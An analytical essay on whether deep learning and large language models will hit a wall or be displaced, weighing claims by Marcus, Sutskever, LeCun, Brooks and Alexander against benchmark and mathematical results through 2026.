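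The wall claims made since 2012 are much better evidence for judging present models than the experience of the 1990s. They concern the same family of systems, they came from people who knew that the systems worked, and many of them are dated, so anyone can check what happened next. A proponent could make most of the case from these claims without mentioning the 1990s.

The case for discounting these claims also has weaknesses. The claims all predicted that the same trend would stop, so ten failures in a row are weaker evidence than ten failures about unrelated technologies. No one has drawn a fair sample of the claims, either. Proponents remember the skeptics who said deep learning would never do something it did a year later, and tend to forget those who were right to doubt Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that it would outperform radiologists within five years.

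### Marcus's prediction of 2022

Marcus's claim was more cautious than his title. He wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. As with Geman and colleagues, more people would read the sweeping version than the cautious one.

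The essay's claim failed as a forecast about the next few years. OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates in August 2022, five months after the essay. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months* (2025), Marcus accepts that GPT-4 was one more "huge advance", though he says he had been agnostic about how many were left. He also grants that he did not foresee how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, might work. By then he had moved his claim to a later date. GISAXS's *Talk:AI predictions*, a wiki page that collects dated forecasts, lists an essay of his from April 2024 offering evidence that LLMs "are reaching a point of diminishing returns", which would mean they had not been close to that point in 2022.

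His list of weaknesses held up better, and Marcus stood by the essay on those grounds in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024). In early 2025 he could point to Deep Research reports that contained invented numbers and muddled reasoning about time, and some of the leading models of late 2026 still guess confidently when they do not know a fact.

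Marcus now describes the essay's thesis differently. He told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, and he writes in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that his target was the idea that "simply" scaling LLMs would get there. The essay did argue this, and no later event has refuted it. But it is a much safer claim than the one about diminishing returns, because every advance short of AGI is compatible with it. In Fortune (2025) he wrote that he had always known scaling "couldn't last forever", a prediction that could not be proven wrong however long the gains continued.

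### The slowdown of 2024 and the reception of GPT-5

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that the leading companies were getting less than they had hoped from larger models. The reports concerned pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered on social media that there was no wall. According to Marcus in Communications of the ACM, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, made a partial concession about scaling pre-training alone but suggested that new scaling laws might hold for inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while working out an answer.

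Nadella's suggestion held up well over the following year. OpenAI had already released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched it with R1 in January 2025. The reports of a slowdown may have been accurate about pre-training at the time, but readers who concluded that AI was about to stop improving were proved wrong within months. Even the claim about pre-training is disputed, since Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic was still getting gains from it.

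GPT-5 had a similar reception. Each earlier number in the series had marked a broad improvement, and Marcus wrote in early 2025 that no existing system deserved the name GPT-5. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users and commentators were disappointed, and some took it as a sign that deep learning had hit a wall. They were probably disappointed in part because they compared it with reasoning models released a few months earlier, which had already made much of the improvement over GPT-4 familiar. Only weeks before the release, AI models had for the first time solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

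### What followed in 2026

Fortune (2026) treats that Olympiad result as the first in a series of mathematical successes. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in geometry, and in July Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a member of staff had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude did not prove it but improved a known bound on a related question.

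Commentators did not overstate this. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". On 20 November, however, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

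Scientific American had described the situation in August correctly, and Schneier had limited his doubts about the end of mathematics to the short term, so neither had said "never". But anyone who took the August reports as a sign that the hypothesis would stay open for years was proved wrong within four months. Statements about what AI cannot do go out of date much faster now than in the 1990s, when they could stay true for fifteen years.

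Broader measures moved in the same direction. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a data insight of September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a period that includes both the reports of a slowdown and the disappointment over GPT-5. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, ahead of the earlier trend and five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Humanity's Last Exam, another broad test, consists of very hard questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% when they introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Anthropic reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), though the model could use tools, so the figures are not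 strictly comparable.

Sutskever, who helped to build AlexNet, has given a reason to be cautious about test scores. In *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the gap between models' test results and their economic effect. Sutskever suggested that companies choose training tasks that resemble the tests because they want good results at launch. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but then has a worse career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100. Such training could explain some of the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam. It explains much less of the progress in mathematics, because nobody can train a model on the answer to an open problem.

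### Did new methods rescue the trend?

A stronger reply from skeptics is that the gains since 2024 came partly from methods other than scaling. Much of the progress in reasoning came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, sometimes over many thousands of steps, and receives a grade for its solution. Training then makes the steps that led to good solutions more likely. Companies also taught their models to use tools, for example to run code or search the web. Marcus counts the need for new techniques as support for his 2022 essay, where he argued that scaling alone would not be enough.

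Marcus deserves part of the credit he claims. In 2022 he recommended symbol manipulation, and he cites the "rule-based reward system" DeepSeek used to train R1 as evidence that it has arrived. Those rules only checked answers during training, and a neural network does the reasoning when R1 solves a problem. Tool use is closer to what he had in mind, because a network that writes and runs a program relies on the kind of symbolic machinery he said it lacked. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis also combined neural and symbolic methods, with Claude helping to find the argument and Lean checking every step.

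Amodei denies that reinforcement learning was a change of course. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with Patel, he described a 2017 memo of his, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that clever techniques matter little and that progress depends on computation, the amount and breadth of data, how long training lasts, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical stability. Predicting text is one such objective, and reaching a goal by reinforcement learning is another. He said that scores on mathematics contests and a wide range of other tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. Patel observed that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning like the ones for pre-training.

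The memo was internal, and Amodei was describing it nine years later. But Gwern's essay is public, and in it Gwern had already imagined, in 2020, a huge pre-trained model as the backbone of an agent that learned by reinforcement on thousands of tasks, "such as coding". So at least some proponents expected pre-training to be combined with reinforcement learning well before anyone needed the combination to explain away a slowdown.

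Amodei claims that AI has improved smoothly despite changes in mood about it, but the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood still finds this somewhat misleading. He compares it to the way people reinterpreted Moore's law, the trend in computer chips, so that it would still hold. If every new source of improvement counts as scaling, then scaling cannot fail as long as anything improves.

Where the gains come from matters to someone deciding whether to spend $10 billion on a larger version of today's model, but not to someone who only wants to know whether AI systems will be more capable in two years. On the latter question, people who ignored the wall claims have done far better since 2022 than those who believed them. Read in light of the past two years, Aschenbrenner's slogan is partly a bet that researchers will find the next method before the current one stops producing gains.

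### Where Sutskever departs from the argument

Sutskever used to be one of the best examples supporting the argument. Gwern lists him among the believers whom the field ignored, and quotes him saying that in the years before AlexNet, once the data and computers were there, neural networks still lacked "conviction". In the November 2025 interview, he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. The text available for pre-training is finite, and he would hardly describe the turn to reinforcement learning as scaling.

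Sutskever's main complaint is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain that, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and coordination for millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, so it less easily explains why people learn them from so few examples. Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning, which researchers could discover and build.

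Three days after the interview appeared, Sutskever qualified it. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports his clarification that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. He therefore makes only one of the two kinds of wall claim, doubting that these improvements will lead all the way to the kind of intelligence he wants to build. He still has faith in neural networks. When Patel mentioned a technical obstacle to one of his ideas, he replied that there was "nothing deep learning can't do".

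He also draws a different lesson from the revival. In the 1990s, he said, people had good ideas but computers so small that their demonstrations convinced nobody. Computation is no longer the bottleneck. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, used more than 64 graphics processors. A company with a new idea can now afford to test it, and Sutskever thinks the field is short of ideas. His own company, Safe Superintelligence, may be moving on to scaling. In July 2026, Yu Yang (2026) reported in the Chinese outlet Huxiu that Nvidia was investing $5 billion in the company and supplying a large amount of computing power. Sutskever said that the company now had research worth scaling.

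### A run of successes can end

Marcus argued in 2022 that scaling laws are observed regularities and, unlike gravity, are not guaranteed to hold. No later result has weakened that point. His example was Moore's law, which held for decades and then arguably began to slow. For most of that time, anyone who predicted its imminent end was wrong. A trend that eventually stops will usually have continued past many predictions of its end, so we should expect a long list of failed wall claims whether the end is two years away or twenty.

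Progress could stop even with every scaling law intact if nobody were willing to pay for the next increase in computation. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million. At the same prices, the thousandfold increase that would take the loss from 1.73 to 1.24 would cost $5 billion, and the next thousandfold increase would cost $5 trillion. Cheaper chips and better methods have greatly reduced such figures, but cutting the loss by another tenth along the same curve still takes ten times the computation.

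The record since 2012 therefore justifies ignoring claims that deep learning is about to hit a wall when they are based on a model's current mistakes. It is a poor reason to ignore a claim based on an estimate of how much of a specific resource is left and when it will run out. Aschenbrenner made roughly that kind of claim in the essay where he told readers never to bet against deep learning. He warned that training ever larger models on more text from the internet could soon hit "serious bottlenecks" because the text was running out.

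## The case that deep learning may be displaced in turn

Skeptics draw a different warning from the same history. The neural network researchers whom the field once ignored now lead it, and skeptics suspect them of repeating their old opponents' mistake. The argument has four steps:

1. In the 2000s, AI researchers united behind methods that neural networks later overtook.
2. They neglected neural networks in the meantime.
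3. Researchers today are at least as united, this time behind deep learning and above all LLMs.
4. Something that they are neglecting may therefore overtake deep learning.

The word "may" makes the conclusion easy to defend, but it also limits what anyone can do with it.

There is good evidence that neural networks were neglected, and LeCun added to it when he spoke to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in a March 2026 episode of *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the field's history. In 2007 the organisers of NIPS turned down a workshop on deep learning, so LeCun, Hinton and Bengio held a "pirate workshop" instead, and hundreds of people came. They had started to say "deep learning" because people were again mocking the term "neural net". In 2011 LeCun's group sent the leading computer vision conference a paper on a network that labelled every pixel of an image with the object it belonged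 to. The network matched the best results in the field and ran fifty times faster than its closest competitor. All three reviewers were very negative, and one asked why anyone would learn features that they could build in by hand. By 2014, LeCun says, the same conference would not accept a paper that did not use neural networks.

The field of the 2000s was less united than the argument implies. LeCun names two different families of methods that displaced neural networks: Bayesian networks, which represent how likely one fact is given others, and kernel methods such as the support vector machine. Researchers agreed more about avoiding neural networks than about what to use instead. They agree much more closely on deep learning today, so the third premise is, if anything, too weak.

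But the reasons for the agreement have changed. LeCun told Mitchell that people dropped neural networks because the theory was unsatisfactory, and preferred methods they could analyse even where those worked less well. Today's AI companies favour LLMs because they get results, even though there is little theory for them. A field that follows results can also go wrong, by neglecting methods that have not yet had the time or money to produce any, but that is a different mistake from the one made in the 1990s.

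### Symbols, dogma and steam

Marcus makes the comparison most directly. In his 2022 essay for Nautilus, he agrees with Hinton that AI researchers once tried to bury deep learning too soon, and then calls Hinton "just as wrong" to do the same to symbol manipulation. He recalls that in 1990 Hinton edited a special journal issue on combining neural networks and symbols. By 2015 Hinton was comparing symbols to the aether, which physicists once believed carried light. Hinton later told European Union leaders that putting more money into symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake", like investing in internal combustion engines in the age of electric cars. Marcus suspects that years of being dismissed had left Hinton with a grudge, though he admits he does not know.

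The contempt was mutual. A reader of Understanding AI who had spent more than thirty years in symbolic AI wrote that he had never thought neural networks could do anything beyond character recognition.

Even if Hinton treats symbols as others once treated his networks, symbolic AI is in a different position from neural networks in 2000. Neural networks were short of data and computing power, both of which later became available. Symbolic programs had decades of support and ran well on ordinary computers. Marcus concedes that they have done poorly at recognising images and speech, and that they have never been good at using large amounts of data. It is hard to name a missing resource that would help them as much as ImageNet and graphics cards helped neural networks.

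His best evidence that the field dismissed symbols too early is a 2021 contest on NetHack, a 1987 computer game in which the player explores a dungeon. The program generates a new dungeon for every game, so memorising past games helps little. A purely symbolic entry beat the best deep learning entries by about three to one. AlexNet was also a surprise contest winner, but other groups soon got similar gains on other problems, whereas the NetHack result led to no comparable shift toward symbolic methods.

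Marcus wants hybrids of symbols and neural networks, and does not expect symbols to replace neural networks either. His example is the spell-checker. A program can learn that "teh" means "the" from logs of how users correct themselves, without any rule of spelling. But Google also corrects "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra", even though probably no user had ever typed that misspelling before. If he is right, deep learning will have to share the field with symbolic methods, a much milder outcome than the support vector machine's displacement in computer vision.

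Timothy B. Lee, who wrote the history in Understanding AI, grants that the leading AI companies are straightforwardly applying the lessons of AlexNet in their belief in training huge models on huge datasets. But he wonders whether the right lesson is the opposite one, that "it's a mistake to become too wedded to conventional wisdom". He has no particular rival to deep learning in mind. Writing in 2024, he thought that scaling might bring another generation or two of impressive results, and that there was "at least a chance" it would stall within a few years, in which case the field would need stubborn nonconformists again.

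Lee himself overlooked neural networks. In the autumn of 2008 he took a course on AI at Princeton and came away thinking they were a backwater, while Fei-Fei Li's team was building ImageNet in the same building. His history also shows that an overlooked advance need not be an algorithm. In 2006 the chip company Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its graphics processors for other kinds of calculation. Investors disliked the expense, and by the end of 2008 the share price had fallen by 70%. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, had not been thinking specifically about AI, yet AlexNet depended on CUDA. This history makes Lee's warning more believable but also harder to act on, because somebody looking for the next big thing in 2009 would have had to notice an old algorithm, an unpopular piece of software and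 a dataset that most researchers thought absurdly large.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (November 2026), extends the argument to every technology. He thinks that neural networks and reinforcement learning could stop being the best answer to new problems, as steam power did around 1900, since "all past technologies have eventually been supplanted by new ones". People first used steam on a large scale in 1712, to pump water out of coal mines. More than fifty years later a better design made steam engines efficient enough to drive factories, and steamboats and locomotives followed. From about 1838 a steamship could carry enough coal to cross an ocean with a profitable cargo, and the steam turbine of 1884 made it possible to burn coal in one place and use the power in another. But steam cars lost to petrol ones, and steam was no use for aeroplanes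 or rockets.

His own example does not quite support that sentence. He notes that steam turbines still turn the heat from coal, gas and nuclear fuel into electricity, and he expects fusion plants to use them too. Steam kept many of its old uses after it stopped spreading to new ones. If deep learning follows the same pattern, it could still be running chatbots and translation services a century from now while some other method controls robots.

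### LeCun's use of the history

LeCun is the most interesting of the skeptics because he was on the losing side the first time. He draws the parallel himself, though he claims less for it than press coverage might suggest. After telling Mitchell how opinion changed at the vision conference, he said that communities get into "very deep local minima", the trap that critics once feared in training neural networks, and have a hard time getting out. He said this can be seen today with LLMs. His point was that researchers dismiss evidence against the common view until it is overwhelming, and then all change their minds at once. He did not argue that LLMs will fail because support vector machines did.

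Journalists have linked the two stories more closely. DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’*, a reprint of a New York Times article from January 2026, sets LeCun's complaint about a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley beside the story of a student who took up neural networks when most researchers thought them hopeless. The reporter, not LeCun, makes that connection. The article does credit LeCun with a version of Brooks's argument limited to AI, that over the past several decades many AI projects looked like the way forward and then stalled.

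The phrase "dead end" is also mainly other people's summary of LeCun's view. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) uses it as a paraphrase. LeCun himself called the expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he calls LLMs superhuman at translation and some coding, but says they are not a path to human-level intelligence. His claim, like Sutskever's, is about where the improvements will lead, so it is compatible with many more years of improvement.

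### World models

LeCun's main reasons are technical, and he gives them without appealing to history in an interview by James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). An LLM cannot predict the next word with certainty, but it can give every possible word a probability because the number of words is limited. A model cannot do the same for video, because even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about $10^{24{,}000}$ possible versions. Most of the detail in video is also unpredictable. For example, nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a driver does not need to.

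LeCun therefore wants systems to ignore what they cannot predict. His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has two neural networks that learn together. An encoder, $\mathrm{Enc}$, turns an observation $x_t$, such as a frame of video, into a shorter, more abstract description. A predictor, $P$, takes that description and an action $a_t$, and guesses the description of what comes next. In its simplest form, training reduces the error

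$$\big\|P(\mathrm{Enc}(x_t),a_t)-\mathrm{Enc}(x_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

If the encoder gives every observation the same description, the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. Much of the work on JEPA goes into preventing this collapse.

A system trained this way has a world model, meaning it can predict what its actions will do. It can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. LeCun compares the choice of description to astronomy. Some planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, and the rules for this are very complicated unless one describes the Earth as another planet orbiting the Sun.

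LeCun thinks people learn such models mostly by watching. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he argues that a child learns more about the world this way than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He told Mitchell that a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher the first time someone asks, and that a seventeen-year-old learns to drive in about twenty hours, while "we still don't have self-driving cars" despite millions of hours of recorded driving. The claim about self-driving cars is out of date, though his point about how much practice machines need still holds. In his 2026 blog post *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks describes a ride he had taken the night before in a driverless taxi in San Francisco, where Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 of them. The taxi dropped him in the wrong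 place, and Brooks notes elsewhere that staff can send the cars instructions remotely.

Another of his arguments has held up less well. DT Next reports his view that the mistakes of LLMs pile up as tasks get longer. The reasoning is sound if nothing catches the mistakes. A system with a 1% chance of error at each step would get through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. But Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tests models, replied in the same article that a system can now try many options before it settles on an answer. Where a computer can check the work, as it can with programs and formal mathematical proofs, mistakes need not pile up. LeCun calls this sort of search "very primitive", and says that a system that does it is no longer a pure LLM. His objection is now strongest where nobody can easily check the steps, which includes most of the physical world.

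No one has yet shown that his alternative works. LeCun says that networks trained without labels to predict abstract descriptions of images now produce better results than any trained with labels. This is encouraging, but recognising images is much less than what a robot needs to do to fill a dishwasher. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, agrees with LeCun that today's technology will not lead to true intelligence, but told the New York Times that LeCun's newer methods are unproven. LeCun also has a stake in the answer, because he left Meta in November 2025 to start AMI Labs, a company that builds world models.

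LeCun wants to replace the LLM, but even if he succeeds, he might not displace deep learning, because the encoder and the predictor in his design are both neural networks with many layers. How large a change this would be depends on how broadly one defines a method.

### The pessimistic induction

Brooks adds in passing that new science has supplanted all past science. Philosophers call a more careful version of this claim the pessimistic induction. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Larry Laudan, 1981) gives the best-known statement of it, as an attack on scientific realism, the view that the success of our best theories is good reason to think them at least roughly true. Laudan listed theories that were successful in their day although the things they described do not exist. Chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that fuels were supposed to give off, and physicists explained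 heat by an invisible fluid called caloric. Since success was a poor sign of truth in those cases, it may be one now. As a forecast, the argument is that present theories will probably be replaced, because successful theories were replaced in the past.

Marcus gives a similar list for AI in Nautilus, where he writes that the field has gone from fad to fad, from expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules) to Bayesian networks to support vector machines. In 2011 the fad was IBM's Watson, which the company pitched as a revolution in medicine and later sold off in parts. Since 2012 it has been deep learning.

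Philosophers often reply to Laudan that the parts of a theory responsible for its success usually survive. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects, believing that light was a vibration in the aether. Physicists later gave up the aether but kept his equations. This objection is even stronger for technology, because engineers have every reason to keep what works. LeCun told Mitchell that when the perceptron fell out of favour in the late 1960s, some of its researchers carried on under the name of "adaptive filters", and that their methods ended up in modems and mobile phones. AlexNet used backpropagation, a method from the 1980s. A successor to deep learning would probably contain much of it.

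Other philosophers reply that scientists have done most of their work in recent decades, and that the best modern theories have survived it. On this view, a list of failures from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries gives too much weight to a time when there was little science. Marcus's list has the same problem. If we count approaches by name, several favourites have come and gone, and deep learning is just the latest. If we count by the amount of research or the number of problems solved, deep learning probably outweighs all the earlier favourites together, and nothing has replaced it yet. Neither way of counting is clearly right.

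The comparison breaks down because Laudan's conclusion, that we should not believe our best theories, has no counterpart for machines. If chemists were right to drop phlogiston, the theory had been false all along, whereas a steam engine still works after somebody invents a better engine. A realist also needs today's theories to stay true for good, while a company that wants to build AGI only needs deep learning to last until it gets there. Deep learning could be replaced eventually, as steam was, and still reach AGI first or help researchers find its replacement.

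### When it might happen

Brooks asks when current methods might run out and how far they can go, and answers both questions with "We do not know." Historical precedents do not settle the matter, because they differ too much in length. Support vector machines led for about fourteen years, which is as long as deep learning has now led computer vision, so a similar run would be ending now. A run as long as the 200 years Brooks credits to steam would last until about 2212.

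Some skeptics have given dates. In January 2018 Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge by 2027, but no earlier than 2023. This is hard to grade because LLMs became the next big thing during those years, and LLMs are deep learning. LeCun has set a tighter deadline, predicting that the industry will recognise the paradigm shift by early 2027, according to the description of a May 2026 podcast episode, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*. LLMs were still setting the records in November 2026, but an industry could recognise a shift years before the new method overtakes the old one. At Brown University, LeCun said that within five years we might at best be convinced that we are on a good path to human intelligence.

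Skeptics make a stronger case by pointing to how long a successor would take to develop than by predicting when it will arrive. Someone has to start work on it before anyone needs it. Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Researchers published the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, and neural networks became the leading method for image labelling in 2012, after people had declared them dead many times. If that pace is typical, any method that replaces deep learning in the 2030s already exists but does not yet work very well. This is a good reason to fund research on rivals now, but it gives investors no reason to expect next year's LLMs to disappoint. Brooks's estimate could also prove too long if AI systems do much of the research.

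### Whether a method stalls first

In principle, LLMs could improve every year until another method overtakes them. Neural networks were still getting better when they fell out of favor in the late 1990s, as Simard's results with handwritten digits showed a few years later. Skeptics sometimes argue that because a rival may overtake deep learning, deep learning will stop improving, but this history does not support that inference.

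The support vector machine is a better case for the skeptics. Li recalls in her memoir, quoted in Understanding AI, that after two ImageNet contests "true progress seemed all but absent". So progress with the favoured method had slowed, on that benchmark at least, just before a neural network beat it. But two contests are a very short record, and no similar slowdown is visible in LLMs today. Krishnan told the New York Times early in 2026 that progress was not slowing down, and that remained true for the rest of the year.

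LeCun can reply that his argument does not require LLM progress to stall. On his view, LLMs may keep improving at translation, coding and mathematics without learning how the physical world works, and a system that did learn this would overtake them at everything that depends on that knowledge. This position is consistent, but it rests on his technical case about video, planning and abstract descriptions, and the fate of the support vector machine adds almost nothing to it.

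### How much a rival would have to beat

Support vector machines never worked across nearly as many fields as deep learning. Because they relied on hand-designed features, a success with images was little help with speech. Deep learning took over one field after another. In the interview with LeCun and Manyika, LeCun recalls that within eighteen months of the first papers on speech, basically every speech recognition system on mobile phones used a neural network. Convolutional networks were soon running the automatic emergency brakes in cars. LeCun told Mitchell that within months of one strong result in machine translation, all the big companies had adopted the same type of network. A challenger today would have to beat deep learning at many tasks, or at something more important than all of them, whereas in 2012 a challenger needed to win only one contest to persuade researchers in one field.

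Steam power is the skeptics' best answer. It was also used very widely, in mines, mills, ships, railways and power stations, but that did not make it any better suited to aeroplanes. A successful technology is most vulnerable in the tasks it has not yet taken on, and for LLMs the obvious candidate is physical work. Brooks, who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, writes that no laboratory has yet demonstrated a robot that can navigate almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. LeCun says that most successes with learning robots depend on training in a simulator first. If another method solved household robotics, it could spread from there, much as deep learning spread from speech and images to language.

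Deep learning works on such a wide range of problems that a complete replacement is unlikely for now, but this range is much weaker evidence against a partial one. It may also help keep a rival method undiscovered, because few researchers have a reason to look for one when deep learning works on almost everything.

### Which rival

The skeptics agree that something is missing but disagree about what it is, so a reader who accepts their whole argument still doesn't know which of them to back. Marcus wants symbols, LeCun wants world models, and Sutton, the reinforcement learning pioneer who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, wants agents that never stop learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents, and he thinks LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. LeCun, however, has long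 been critical of reinforcement learning. He likes to say that if intelligence is a cake, reinforcement learning is the cherry on top, because a system learns so little from a single number for success or failure.

The proposals overlap. LeCun told Mitchell that planning with a world model goes back to ideas from classical AI, where search was central. This puts his position closer to Marcus's than either of them usually makes it sound. Sutton also wants systems that learn from what happens when they act. All three think that learning to predict text is not enough, and they could be right about that even if all their proposals fail.

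Skeptics can also reply that nobody has to pick the winner in advance, and that it is sensible to pursue several approaches when the outcome is uncertain, as Newell wanted to do at Carnegie Mellon. The revival supports this advice, because even the people who were right about neural networks were wrong about the details. LeCun recalls that before 2012 he, Hinton, Bengio and Ng were all "obsessed" with unsupervised learning as the way to train deep networks, but AlexNet did not use it. He also spent at least ten years training networks to predict video, hoping they would come to understand the world. In the interview with LeCun and Manyika, he admits that he did not expect the approach to succeed mainly with text, where it produced the LLM.

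## What would count as a new paradigm

If a system built on LeCun's world models overtakes LLMs, he could reasonably say that the dominant paradigm has fallen, and a scaling proponent could reasonably say that deep learning has won again. Skeptics and proponents often expect much the same events but disagree about how big a change must be to count as a new paradigm.

### Six sizes of paradigm

Today's leading models belong to a series of categories, each narrower than the one above it:

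1. *Machine learning*: programs that learn from data instead of following rules that somebody wrote.
2. *Neural networks*: one kind of machine learning, alongside the support vector machine and others.
3. *Deep learning*: neural networks with many layers.
4. *The transformer*: a deep network built around attention, an operation that updates the description of each word with information from other words in the text, weighted by relevance.
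5. *The LLM*: a very large network, nowadays nearly always a transformer, that first learns to predict text.
6. *The current training recipe*: an LLM plus further training, which since 2024 has included a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

In 2012 computer vision researchers replaced kernels and hand-designed features with neural networks, but kept their datasets, their benchmarks and their commitment to learning from examples. A change of the same size today would replace neural networks with another way of learning. Replacing the transformer with a better deep network would be a smaller change.

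LeCun expects a change at the level of the LLM. *From language models to world models*, an article by the French data protection authority (CNIL), quotes him in Le Monde in January 2026 calling AI that understands the physical world "the third revolution in AI", after deep learning and chatbots. By this count, the second revolution took place within deep learning. The third might still use transformers, since LeCun's former group at Meta built versions of JEPA for images and video out of them. These versions differ from LLMs in what the network learns to predict.

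Marcus's hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs would change something higher on the list than LeCun's plan would, because part of the system would not learn at all. But they would keep deep learning and add to it.

The deepest change would be to replace the model neuron, the way networks are organised and the way they learn. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) writes that today's networks still rest on a model of the neuron that researchers developed between 1943 and 1960, which he calls extraordinarily primitive compared with what neuroscience has learned since. He sees a huge financial incentive for this change. Training a new model costs billions of dollars, and the weights of a large one fill more than a terabyte, too much for a phone or a cheap robot. But he expects several candidates and no clear winner by 2036, and thinks displacing current methods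 will take much longer than that.

Brooks counted a smaller change, a single new kind of deep network, when he graded his 2018 forecast of a "next big thing" beyond deep learning. In early 2023 he guessed that it might be a combination of neural networks and symbols, but a year later he decided that it was clearly LLMs and marked the forecast correct.

Some proponents also expect the transformer to be replaced. Dubach writes in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that Sam Altman is betting on a new architecture that would be as big a gain as the transformer was over the LSTM, an older network for processing sequences. One reason to look for a replacement is that attention compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Hybrid models already blur the boundary between transformers and other architectures by including recurrent layers, which read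 a text in order and keep a running summary. The research institute Ai2 compared such hybrids with its transformers and found some evidence that the hybrids were better at predicting words such as nouns and verbs. If a hybrid replaces the transformer, Altman could be right without conceding anything to LeCun.

### Alexander's argument

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts the skeptics' main premise but argues that it gives little reassurance to people who worry about AGI. He arranges the discoveries behind today's chatbots as an evolutionary tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI would share with LLMs. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun and Marcus both think the field went wrong with the transformer and the LLM, so the question is how long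 another advance of that size will take.

His answer relies on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. Suppose we come across a thing at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed, $u$, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the thing is $a$ years old, its whole life will be $a/u$ years, and it will last more than another $t$ years whenever $u$ is below $a/(a+t)$. The chance of that is

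$$P(\text{lasts more than } t \text{ more years})=\frac{a}{a+t}$$

By this estimate, the chance that something of age $a$ ends within $t$ years is $t/(a+t)$. This equals one half when $t=a$, so the median wait is the thing's present age, and one quarter when $t=a/3$. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a median of nine years and one chance in four of a successor within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning from 2010, so its median is sixteen years, with one chance in four of a successor within about five. He therefore argues that even someone who is sure that AGI needs another advance on this scale should allow a 25% chance that the advance comes in the next three to five years, which is about when people who expect LLMs to reach AGI on their own think it will arrive.

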